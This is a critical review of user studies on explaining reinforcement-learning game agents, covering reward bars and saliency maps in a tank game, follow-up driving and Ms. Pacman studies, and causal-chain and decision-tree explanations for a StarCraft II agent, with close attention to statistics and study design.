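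The researchers pooled the groups to find out whether bars or maps had produced the benefit. Pooling cannot settle this, because the people who saw both displays are counted in both the bars average and the maps average. If average scores were 40 in the control group, 40 with maps alone, 40 with bars alone and 63 with both, neither display would help by itself. Yet people who saw bars would average 51.5, against 40 for those who did not, and the pooled difference for maps would be the same. If the averages were instead 40, 50, 53 and 63, each display would help by itself, but the pooled differences would be similar, at 13 points for bars and 10 for maps. The pooled result does support the claim that bars helped on average across people with and without maps.

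Anderson and colleagues do not report how each single-display group compared with the control group, which would be the direct test. They state only that people needed the combined explanation to score significantly higher than the control group, which implies that neither display achieved this alone. Bars or maps could still help on their own, because with about 31 people per group, a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about half the time.

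The group with both displays also saw more than the two single displays combined. Its members could view four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one, for the action the agent chose. Some of the advantage of the group with both displays could therefore come from the additional maps.

Part of the benefit of the reward bars may have come from one sentence in the tutorial rather than from the bars themselves. The tutorial introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which comes close to stating that the agent tries to maximize its score. Participants earned 25 points for mentioning that idea alone, and 36 of the 46 who mentioned it had seen bars.

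Game experience mattered most for participants who saw no explanations. In the control group, experienced players tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), while in the two groups that saw reward bars the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative. The bars may have given newcomers some of what others knew from playing, but correlations in groups of about 30 are imprecise.

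People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The difference was moderate in size.

### The agent's learned fear of hitting its friends

The reward bars showed a flaw in the agent. In many situations, the bar for damage to friends was strongly negative even for an attack on an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's paranoia and traced it to the SARSA algorithm.

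During training, the agent sometimes picked a target at random to discover actions it would not otherwise try. The share of random moves fell from 90% to 10% as training went on, and some of these moves hit friends. SARSA updates its estimate for each move using the action the agent takes next, random or not, so the loss from accidentally attacking a friend also lowers the estimate for the move before it. Over thousands of games, the estimates come to include the expected loss from future accidents. Q-learning would leave these accidents out because it uses the best available next action instead.

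A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two of the four targets are always friends, and that hitting one loses 100 points. If 10% of moves are random, 5% of all moves hit a friend by accident, which loses an average of 5 points per move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future losses in a game that continues indefinitely add up to 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 45 points. The bar for friendly damage would therefore show −45 even for a safe attack on an enemy. It would still show −45 after training, when the random moves stop, because the estimates do not change.

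Such an agent also undervalues a longer life, because living longer means more moves and therefore more expected accidents. The participant whose description scored highest noticed this, writing that from the third decision point on, the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction because it weighted possible damage to its allies so heavily.

Only eight participants described the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the half of participants who saw them is about 3 in 1,000. The researchers picked this idea from 18 after looking at the answers, which weakens the result somewhat, but the bars displayed the exaggerated losses directly, which is a reason to believe it. The other 54 people who saw bars did not mention the flaw.

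The bars were sound in Kulesza's sense because they accurately displayed the agent's estimates, but those estimates were wrong about the future. Users could be misled if they treat the bars as a forecast of the game, though they might find the error if they compare the bars with what happens next.

Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was close to death, attacking wherever it could do the most damage. Of the 15 people who pointed this out, ten had seen saliency maps. About half would have seen them even if the maps made no difference, so this is weak evidence.

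### What people predicted

No group got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decision points. Accuracy depended much more on the situation. At points 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At point 5, for instance, the agent had only one enemy it could attack.

At point 4, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend from an enemy tank. Anderson and colleagues report that 77% of participants failed to predict this, although their count of 19 correct predictions would make it 85%. Many expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or threatened a friend. None of the six reward types covers enemy tanks, which would explain why the agent ignored them whenever it had another enemy to attack.

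Of the 19 people who predicted correctly at point 4, 13 had seen reward bars. At all three decision points where the map contained an enemy tank, both groups with bars did better than both groups without them. This is the best evidence that bars helped people predict, because the three situations are alike and the bars showed the relevant fact.

At point 10, by contrast, all 32 people in the rewards group predicted wrongly. Random guesses among four targets would produce that result only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the participants probably shared a mistaken rule. One of them had expected the agent to attack the large fort with the least health, but it chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. The group with both displays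 did best at this point, but no better than chance, so the evidence for this suggestion is mostly a few participants' comments.

At points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both displays had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. The researchers attributed this to too much information. At point 6, one participant with both displays tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a preference for enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target. A control participant simply picked the enemy with the lowest health, which was correct.

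These two answers help to explain why good descriptions don't guarantee good predictions. According to the rubric, the agent prefers healthy targets, so the participant who predicted wrongly had used a rule that was right overall and would earn points in a description, but it failed in this case. The control participant's rule contradicted the rubric.

Response times support the idea that the combined display burdened participants. At every decision point, seeing both displays added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added together. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times in the other three groups combined. However, they also had up to four times as many maps to read as the saliency group, so the delay could have come from the amount of material rather than the difficulty of combining two kinds of explanation.

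In the journal version, Anderson and colleagues report that people in the rewards group often predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next bars would look like. They did this at 3.5 of the 14 points on average, compared with 1.0 in the saliency group. They also referred to the current state of the game less than any other group, at 9.1 points compared with 11.6 in the control group. The bars were some distance from the map on the screen, so people with limited time may have looked at one and neglected the other.

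### Does each situation need its own explanation?

Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single type of explanation suits every situation or person. They recommend letting people call up explanations when they need them, rather than having to deal with all of them at once. This is sensible advice, but the participants' predictions support it only in part. One of the four groups will come first at each of the 14 decision points even if explanations have no effect, and the researchers do not report tests of accuracy at individual points. They argue that averaging over all the points would cancel out real effects. That may be true, but useless explanations would also produce an average difference near zero. The researchers themselves consider it unclear whether reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

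The small game made the experiment possible but limits what the results can show about RTS games. The agent controlled one tank, had at most a handful of targets, and waited while people studied each decision for up to eight minutes. Even so, four actions with six reward types produced 24 bars, each with five saliency maps, for a total of 120 maps. In StarCraft II, a complete display would be impossible to read. A designer would have to choose which actions and parts of the game to include, and viewers' understanding of the agent would depend on that choice.

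### Later tests of reward bars

Two later studies tested reward bars outside RTS games. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities in a highway driving simulation and in Ms. Pacman. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Participants saw selected moments of an agent's behaviour, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards the agent valued more, or whether it valued both equally.

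The results cover 127 people for driving and 159 for Ms. Pacman. Reward bars significantly improved judgements in both (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Ms. Pacman). Septon and colleagues also checked that splitting the reward did not make the driving agent noticeably worse at its task.

These results are clearer than those from the tank game, but this test was also easier to answer using reward bars. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed how much of each reward the agent expected. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The bars were less useful when two values were close. One Ms. Pacman agent valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills, and the two groups with bars recognized this in just 20% and 31% of cases.

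An earlier experiment had found little benefit from adding saliency maps to summaries of an agent's play. Septon and colleagues offer two reasons why bars might do better. First, non-experts find it hard to infer from a map how the marked features affect a decision, whereas bars show what the agent expects to gain. Second, a saliency method applied after training may not represent the network accurately, while the bars come directly from the values the agent uses to choose. The experiments also differed in that people with bars saw still images instead of videos, which may have made the details easier to study.

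In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) paired reward bars with short videos in the same driving simulation. Each video showed what happened after the agent's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. In the first study, 115 participants each saw one type of display. In the second, 49 participants each saw the bars, the videos and the two combined.

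| Display | Correct judgements, first study | Correct judgements, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Selected moments only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than either display alone (p < 0.001), while bars and videos did not differ significantly. These studies support combining explanations more strongly than the tank experiment does, because they compared the combination directly with each display alone. However, according to Amitai and colleagues' description, the combination showed bars for both the chosen and second-choice actions, while the bars-only display showed them only for the chosen action. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars.

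The participants in the second study did not favour the display that helped them most. Of the 49, 28 ranked videos alone first and 26 ranked the combination last, one of them calling it too confusing.

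## Causal chains as answers to why and why not: a StarCraft II study with 120 participants

Reward bars show how much an agent expects to gain from an action, but not how the gain comes about. For example, they might show that a supply depot is worth 40 points, but not that depots let the agent train more soldiers, who then destroy enemy buildings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built explanations from such causal chains. They argue that people understand the world through cause and effect, and explain events partly by considering what could have happened instead. Their system therefore explains both why a StarCraft II agent took an action and why it did not take another one.

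### Structural causal models

The chains come from a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and the equations that connect them. Madumal and colleagues took the idea from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who illustrate it in *Causes and Explanations* with a forest fire. The variable F is 1 if there is a fire and 0 if there is not. In the same way, L records whether lightning strikes and ML whether an arsonist lights a match. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is

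F = max(L, ML)

If the forest is so wet that a fire takes both, the equation is F = min(L, ML).

These equations run in one direction. A lit match can cause a fire, but a fire started by lightning does not light the match. To find what would have happened without the arsonist, one sets ML to 0 and recalculates every variable that depends on it. If lightning struck, the forest still burns under the first equation but not under the second. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), the key role of the equations is to define what happens under such outside interventions.

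Formally, a structural causal model is a pair M = (𝒮, ℱ), where 𝒮 = (𝒰, 𝒱, ℛ) lists the variables and their possible values, and ℱ is the set of equations. The exogenous variables, 𝒰, such as whatever makes the arsonist decide to act, get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable in 𝒱 gets its value from its own equation in ℱ. ℛ gives the range of values each variable can take.

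Madumal and colleagues define an explanation as the causes of an event that the listener does not already know. By this definition, a professional player and a novice need different answers to the same question. But their system has no information about what a listener knows, so it gives everyone the same answer.

### Adding the agent's actions

A structural causal model has no separate component for an agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues therefore define an action influence model, in which each arrow between two variables applies only when the agent takes a particular action. A variable can have several equations, one for each action or set of actions that affects it.

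Madumal and colleagues reduced StarCraft II to four actions and nine variables for their agent. Three variables count workers, supply depots and barracks. Three describe the agent's army (its size, health and location), one gives the enemy's location, and two count the enemy units and buildings that the agent has destroyed. When the agent trains soldiers, their number depends on the number of supply depots, S, and barracks, B. This is one equation in their model, and they write it as F_An.Am(S, B), where An is the number of soldiers and Am is the action of training them.

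Each action starts a chain of arrows that ends at the count of destroyed units or the count of destroyed buildings. In the model, these end points represent the agent's rewards, and the explanations present them as its goals.

| Action | Causal chain |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Supply depots → soldiers → destroyed enemy units and buildings |
| Build a barracks | Barracks → soldiers → destroyed enemy units and buildings |
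| Train soldiers | Soldiers → destroyed enemy units and buildings |
| Attack | Destroyed enemy units and buildings |

### Answering a why question

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program finds the arrow for that action and follows the graph until it reaches the rewards. The complete answer contains every variable on the way, which could overwhelm the listener in a large graph. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which includes only the variable that the action changes first, the variable immediately before the reward, and the reward itself.

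Suppose a larger graph had the chain workers → minerals → barracks → soldiers → destroyed buildings. The minimally complete answer to "Why did you train a worker?" would mention only workers, soldiers and destroyed buildings. The first variable gives the immediate reason for the action. The end of the chain gives the goal, which the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton found to be the most important part of explaining an action.

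In the StarCraft II graph, this shortening removes nothing. Soldiers are the only variable between supply depots and the rewards, so the short answer and the complete answer are the same. No other chain is longer, so the experiment could not show whether people are better off with the short version.

### Answering a why-not question

For a why-not question, the program compares the causal chain of the action the agent took with that of the action the viewer asked about, and reports the differences. Madumal and colleagues call the result a minimally complete contrastive explanation.

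In their example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings. It builds another supply depot, and the viewer asks why it did not build a barracks. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the chain for the supply depot, with the current values of the variables.
2. It takes the chain for the barracks.
3. It works out the conditions under which building a barracks would have been the better choice. These match the current state except that there are three supply depots.
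4. It compares the two sets of values. Only the number of depots differs, with S = 1 in the actual game and S = 3 in the alternative.
5. It fills in a sentence template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

The finished sentence contains neither the 1 nor the 3. A viewer learns that the agent wants more depots, but not how many would make it switch to barracks, which they would need to know to predict the switch. The sentence also leaves out the soldiers, the link that explains the others, although participants saw the relevant part of the graph next to the text. In the 2019 version of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, the corresponding example includes a number, with the remark that two barracks are optimal. Both versions report the same experiment,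 so participants may have read answers in this more informative form.

It is also unclear how the program arrives at three depots. According to the formal definition, it keeps the variables that come before the alternative action at their current values and uses the equations to calculate those that come after. Supply depots do not come after barracks in the chain, so this rule would leave them at one. The three is most likely the number of depots the model's equation predicts for a player with 12 workers.

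### What the program learns and what people draw

The researchers drew the graph by hand, including the direction of every arrow. The program learned only the equations, which specify how strongly one variable affects another. During training, it stored each step of play as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then fitted the equations to random samples of these records by regression, which estimates one quantity from others. A record of the agent building a supply depot updated only the equation for supply depots, F_S.As(W), whose input is the number of workers.

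For example, the program might learn that the number of soldiers after a training order is about 1 + 2S + 5B, where S is the number of supply depots and B is the number of barracks. With two depots and one barracks, the equation predicts 10 soldiers, and with a second barracks it predicts 15. The number of soldiers already on the map is not an input, because no variable in the model can depend on itself. The equation therefore gives the usual army size for a base of that size in the agent's own games. A number described as optimal in an answer may be little more than typical for this agent.

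Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. Their algorithm uses each equation to calculate a variable's expected value, compares it with the current value, and picks the action tied to the variable with the largest gap. If the equations predict three depots and two barracks, and the agent has one depot and two barracks, the algorithm predicts that the agent will build a depot. This assumes that the agent will act on the variable furthest from its expected value.

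With linear regression, this method predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II, slightly more than with more complex regression methods. In five simpler test environments, the figure ranged from 56.9% for a walking robot to 83.8% for balancing a pole on a cart. The 94.7% suggests that the equations capture some of the agent's habits, but it is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent took each action, because an agent that trains soldiers most of the time would be easy to predict.

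Unlike reward bars, this method does not require access to the agent's Q-values or a reward split into types. It works from records of play, so it can be added to an agent trained by any common algorithm. However, the agent's network may not rely on the relationships in the graph.

### The relevant-variable baseline

Madumal and colleagues compared their explanations with a simpler kind based on *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). The system in that paper explained recommendations such as which courses a student should take next. It calculated the best action from known rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another, rather than learning by trial and error.

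Khan and colleagues explain an action by how often it is likely to lead to an important state. In one example, the reason given for recommending a pair of courses is that they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other choice. The number is the expected count of visits to the state, so it can exceed 1 if the state can recur. Their first template also includes a statement that the count is the highest, or the lowest, of any action.

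The system gives only as many of these reasons as it needs to prove that the recommended action is best, which Khan and colleagues call a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose one choice of courses is worth 104 points, 86 for completing the degree and 18 for covering enough subjects, and the next best choice is worth 80. The 86 points alone exceed 80, so one reason is enough, provided the other reward cannot be negative. If the next best choice were worth 95, the system would have to give both reasons.

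Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students three such explanations each. In 59% of the 111 responses, the students said they could understand the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it had helped them decide. Students also repeatedly asked for a way to compare the recommendation with the courses they preferred, in effect asking a why-not question. The researchers then extended the system to fill in the same templates for the student's own choice.

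The StarCraft II experiment kept little of this. Its baseline used the first template, but the example that Madumal and colleagues give is just "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P", with a small graph. It contains no frequency, no comparison with other actions and no proof that the action is best. The experiment therefore compared causal chains with a statement of one effect of an action, so we can learn little from it about Khan and colleagues' full method.

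### How the experiment worked

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned 120 people evenly to four groups of 30:

- The causal group received answers from the action influence model.
- The detailed causal group received answers from a version of the graph that split actions into smaller steps, such as selecting a worker, choosing a type of building and choosing a position.
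- The relevant-variable group received the sentences based on Khan and colleagues' template.
- The remaining group watched the videos without explanations.

The participants rated their gaming experience at 3.38 out of 5 on average, but their StarCraft II experience at 2.02. They first watched five clips to learn to recognize the agent's actions, and could continue only if they passed a test. Next, they watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute match between the agent and the game's built-in opponent. After each clip, they could ask as many why and why-not questions as they liked by choosing an action from a menu. They then rated the explanation on the satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues.

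The test of understanding used eight new clips of ten seconds each. After each clip, participants predicted which of three actions the agent would take next, or answered "I don't know". Four clips showed behaviour that participants could explain with a causal chain they had already seen, though with different numbers. The other four showed new behaviour that required them to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

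According to the 2019 version, participants could still see the earlier explanations while they made their predictions. Their scores therefore partly reflect how useful the explanations were as notes, as well as what people had learned from them. The group without explanations had no such notes.

### What people predicted

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
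| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

Participants without explanations made correct predictions 53% of the time, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. Their average score was barely above the 8 points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every question, but that comparison understates what they knew. Random guessing would have averaged only 5.3 points, because two guesses in three would earn nothing.

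Participants hardly ever chose "I don't know". When Madumal and colleagues rescored the test to give this answer zero points, the group averages fell by at most 0.1 points, equivalent to fewer than ten of the 960 predictions. The percentages in the table come from the rescored averages. According to the 2019 version, participants could earn a bonus of 50 cents for every point above 13, which may have encouraged them to guess.

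The four groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). Madumal and colleagues then compared every pair of groups, correcting for the number of comparisons. The confidence intervals in the next table give the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Difference in mean score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and no explanation | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
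| Causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal and no explanation | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables and no explanation | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

These values are from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the p-values for the two significant comparisons, but the larger difference should have the smaller p-value when the groups are the same size.

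The causal group scored the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight than the group without explanations, a substantial gain from a few short texts. Its advantage over the relevant-variable group is less certain. The data are compatible with a true difference of 0.1 points, which would be too small to matter in practice, and with one of 3.8 points, which would be almost two extra correct predictions.

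The detailed causal explanations did not significantly outperform either baseline. The two causal groups also did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not show that the extra detail did harm. A small loss would not be surprising, because an explanation that divides building a barracks into choosing a worker and a position gives people more to read and no better idea of the strategy. Detecting a loss that small would require a larger study.

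Participants did slightly worse on the new behaviour than on the familiar behaviour. In the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33). This may be because the answers taught them little about the agent, or because confused people asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from the answers. Madumal and colleagues do not separate the benefits of why and why-not answers, even though Lim and colleagues had found that people understood a system better after why explanations than after why-not explanations.

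### Satisfaction and trust

Madumal and colleagues report four items from the satisfaction scale, each rated from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the causal group's average rating was.

| Item | Compared with no explanation | p-value | Compared with relevant variables | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.71 | 0.061 | +0.87 | 0.012 |
| Sufficient detail | +0.75 | 0.039 | +1.01 | 0.002 |
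| Satisfying | +0.63 | 0.082 | +0.74 | 0.029 |
| Understanding | +0.33 | 0.497 | +0.40 | 0.316 |

Participants rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable sentences on every item except understanding, but significantly higher than no explanation only on sufficient detail. The relevant-variable group gave slightly lower ratings on all four items than the group that saw no explanations. This may be because a sentence that names one effect of an action draws attention to how much it leaves out.

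People in the causal group predicted the agent better than those in either baseline group but did not report significantly better understanding, so their self-ratings alone would not have shown the effect. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, too, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance.

The researchers had also predicted that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. The causal groups reported somewhat more confidence in the agent and rated it somewhat more predictable, reliable and safe, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

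If the agent did play poorly, participants were right not to trust it more. But the explanations did little to help them reach that judgement. The explanations present every action, even a mistake, as desirable because it serves the goal of destroying the enemy.

### Knowledge of the game and knowledge of the agent

The prediction scores are good evidence that the causal explanations helped people anticipate this agent, but weaker evidence that people learned how it makes decisions. Most participants had little experience with StarCraft II, and the graph contains basic facts, such as that a player needs depots and barracks to train soldiers and needs soldiers to destroy the enemy. Someone who learns these facts can predict that an agent with no barracks will build one before it trains soldiers, but the same knowledge would help them predict almost any competent player.

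The relevant-variable group received much less of this information, and the group without explanations had only what it could pick up from the clips. Some or all of the causal group's advantage could therefore come from learning the rules of the game. Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between StarCraft II experience and scores (p = 0.45). This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of the game was decisive, but they suggest that their simplified scenario may have differed too much from the normal game for experience to help. A better test would include a group that reads a guide to the game that is the same length as the causal explanations and doesn't mention the agent. Recruiting experienced players would also help, because they would have little to learn about the rules.

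The why answers in particular contain little about the individual agent. One agent might build a second depot as early as possible and another might wait until it has run out of room for soldiers, but the graph would produce the same chain for both. Only the numbers, which come from the agent's own games, could show the difference. A later paper on the method, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), objects that the equations model the environment rather than the agent's policy.

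A hand-drawn graph also limits which reasons an explanation can contain. StarCraft players sometimes place supply depots across a ramp to block enemy troops. If an agent had learned to do this, the system would still answer that it built the depot to have more depots and destroy more enemies, because the graph has no arrow from depots to defence. The system also could not have revealed a fault like the exaggerated fear of hitting friends that reward bars exposed in the tank game. People who draw the graph include the reasons that make sense to them, so it can leave out the mistaken reasons that a viewer looking for faults needs to see.

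Madumal and colleagues argue that the direction of cause and effect is much easier to specify than the equations, and that the assumptions can be tested with data. This is plausible for nine variables. But regression will fit equations to any set of causal arrows, so a good fit does not show that the arrows are right. For instance, if barracks and soldiers both become more numerous as a match goes on, an equation based on an arrow from soldiers to barracks would also fit well.

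The sentences also differed in more than causal structure. The causal answers named the agent's goal, while the relevant-variable sentences named only an immediate effect. Adding "in order to destroy the enemy" to the baseline might have narrowed the gap. The study shows that explanations combining a causal chain, a goal and a contrast worked better than a sparse sentence, but it doesn't show which of these parts people needed.

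The follow-up study in *Distal Explanations* offers a partial replication. It compared causal explanations with no explanation in three scenarios, with 30 people for each combination of scenario and explanation. In the scenario most like the original, people with causal explanations predicted 53% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 38% for people without explanations. This difference was significant in a test that treated every prediction as independent (p = 0.019), but each person made four predictions, and these were probably related. A t-test on participants' scores gave p = 0.056. In the other two scenarios, the gains were smaller and not significant, at 9 percentage points for a rescue mission and 4 for a building task that people shared with the agent.

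Extending the method to the full game would be difficult. AlphaStar chose among several hundred types of action, compared with four here, and someone would have to decide which variables each affects. The researchers also assumed linear relationships between variables, which they list as a limitation. This assumption fits poorly with a game in which a twentieth barracks is useless to a player who can't afford to train soldiers in it. Saulières considers the hand-crafted graph the method's main shortcoming and describes later work in which programs learn the graph from data instead.

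## Naming the action that comes next: three StarCraft II scenarios with 90 participants

*Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) followed up their study of causal chains. It first examined how people explain a StarCraft II agent in their own words. Thirty participants watched an agent play and received either a plain description of its behaviour, sentences about relevant variables, or causal explanations. They then watched new behaviour and explained it themselves. Each participant did this eight times, for a total of 240 explanations.

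The researchers labelled these texts with nine themes. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game. What the agent would do later was the third most common theme. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". The paper's introduction overstates this finding by describing the explanations as predominantly about future actions.

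People also explain each other's actions this way. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives the example that Mary opened the fridge to get some milk, and notes that even children readily offer such explanations. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), people attribute intentions to an agent as long as they can find a purpose in its actions and those actions are not entirely random. The 240 texts are therefore good evidence of what people like to hear in an explanation, but not evidence that the agent looked ahead.

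### Actions that make other actions possible

Madumal and colleagues connect these references to the future with opportunity chains, which McClure and Hilton had studied in human explanations. In an opportunity chain, A enables B, and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes overnight, and someone slips on the ice. The storm made it possible to slip on ice but did not itself make anyone slip.

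In StarCraft II, building a barracks enables the agent to train soldiers, and training soldiers causes its army to grow. Madumal and colleagues call training soldiers the distal action, meaning the action that depends most on the agent carrying out its current one. Their earlier causal graph included this action, because the arrow from barracks to soldiers applied only when the agent trained soldiers, but the sentences that participants read left it out.

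### Explaining the game and explaining the policy

Madumal and colleagues point out that the equations in their earlier method describe the game rather than the agent's policy. The equations can show why a barracks would be useful, but not why the agent decided to build one.

An explanation of the policy would have to give the conditions under which this particular agent builds a barracks. A novice may need an explanation of the game to follow a match, but someone who wants to predict what one agent will do or find its faults needs an explanation of its policy.

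To find such conditions, Madumal and colleagues fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour as a surrogate. Each state goes through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether there are more than two barracks, until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which names an action.

### How the program builds an answer

In the paper's main example, the agent has three barracks and at most five soldiers. It builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why, or why it did not build a barracks. The program works as follows:

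1. During training, it stores each state together with the action the agent took, and fits the tree to these pairs. The tree may have only as many leaves as the agent has actions, which here means four.
2. It follows the current state through the tree. "At most five soldiers" and "more than two barracks" lead to the leaf for building a supply depot.
3. For a why question, it keeps only the variables on this path that also lie on the causal chain of the action, and adds the goal at the end of the chain. The depot's chain runs through soldiers, so the number of soldiers stays in the answer. (The paper's example keeps the number of barracks instead, which appears to be a slip, since barracks are not on that chain.)
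4. For a why-not question, it moves a variable just past its boundary in the tree. It changes the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99 and runs the altered state through the tree, which now leads to building a barracks. The answer contrasts the two numbers.
5. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action from the preceding states and actions. The program includes this action only if it belongs to the causal chain of the current action.
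6. It fills in a sentence template.

The filter in step 3 keeps the answer short and causal, but it can remove the condition that determined the agent's action. With five soldiers, the agent builds a depot if it has more than two barracks, and a barracks otherwise. The why answer omits the number of barracks and keeps the number of soldiers, which would be the same in both cases. A viewer learns that the number of barracks made the difference only by asking the why-not question.

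Step 4 is also limited because, as Madumal and colleagues describe it, it moves only one boundary at a time. If the agent would choose an action only after two variables change, the program may never find the conditions for that action.

### Two answers to "why not build barracks?"

Madumal and colleagues compare the old and new explanations with a second example. The agent has ten soldiers and is training more, and the viewer asks why it did not build a barracks. In paraphrase, the answers are:

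- **Causal:** Training soldiers is more desirable because it leads to more soldiers, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.
- **Distal:** The agent has fewer soldiers than the optimal number of 18. Training soldiers is more desirable because it enables an attack, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The distal answer adds a number and a later action, so a viewer can predict that the agent will keep training soldiers until it has about 18 and then attack. The causal answer doesn't indicate when the training will stop.

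However, neither answer mentions barracks. For this question, the paper contrasts the actual ten soldiers with a counterfactual five, so a direct answer would be that the agent would have built a barracks if it had had no more than five soldiers. The paper does not explain where the 18 comes from. It is most likely the tree's boundary between training and attacking, which would answer the question of why the agent did not attack. As in the earlier method, "optimal" may mean little more than typical for this agent.

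The word "enable" is also imprecise. The recurrent network learned from recorded games which action in the causal chain came next, but an action can follow another without depending on it. An agent needs a barracks to train soldiers, for example, but an agent with ten soldiers can already attack.

### Whether the agent acted for the sake of a later action

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter test of whether an agent took one action to set up another. They forbid the later action, let the agent plan again, and measure how much less likely the earlier action becomes. This drop is the strategic link score:

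score = π(a | s) − π′(a | s)

Here π is the original policy and π′ is the policy planned without the later action. As an invented example, suppose an agent in some state builds a barracks with probability 0.9. If it replans for a game in which it cannot train soldiers, the probability falls to 0.1. The score is then 0.8, which shows that the agent built the barracks mainly to train soldiers. If the probability had stayed at 0.9, the score would be 0, and the agent must have had another use for the barracks.

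Records of play alone cannot settle this. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez give an example in which two different reward functions lead to the same policy, but the score is 1 under one and 0 under the other. In StarCraft II, an agent that earns points only for destroying enemies might build the same barracks as one that also earns points for every building. The distal model learns from what the agents did, so it would name the same later action for both, which could be the wrong reason for the second agent.

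Hüyük and Doshi-Velez demonstrate the stricter test on small mazes, where an agent picks up a key to open a door and replanning is quick. For a StarCraft II agent, the test might require a new round of training for every pair of actions.

### How closely the tree follows the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested how often the tree correctly predicted the agent's next action in 100 games after training. The table compares the tree's accuracy with that of the most accurate of three versions of the earlier equations, and with that of a tree with no size limit.

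| Task | Earlier equations | Small tree | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Walking robot | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

In StarCraft II, the small tree made about half as many errors as the equations. It also did much better than the unlimited tree, which probably memorized noise in its training data. That data was collected throughout the agent's training, so it included moves by earlier, less skilled versions of the agent.

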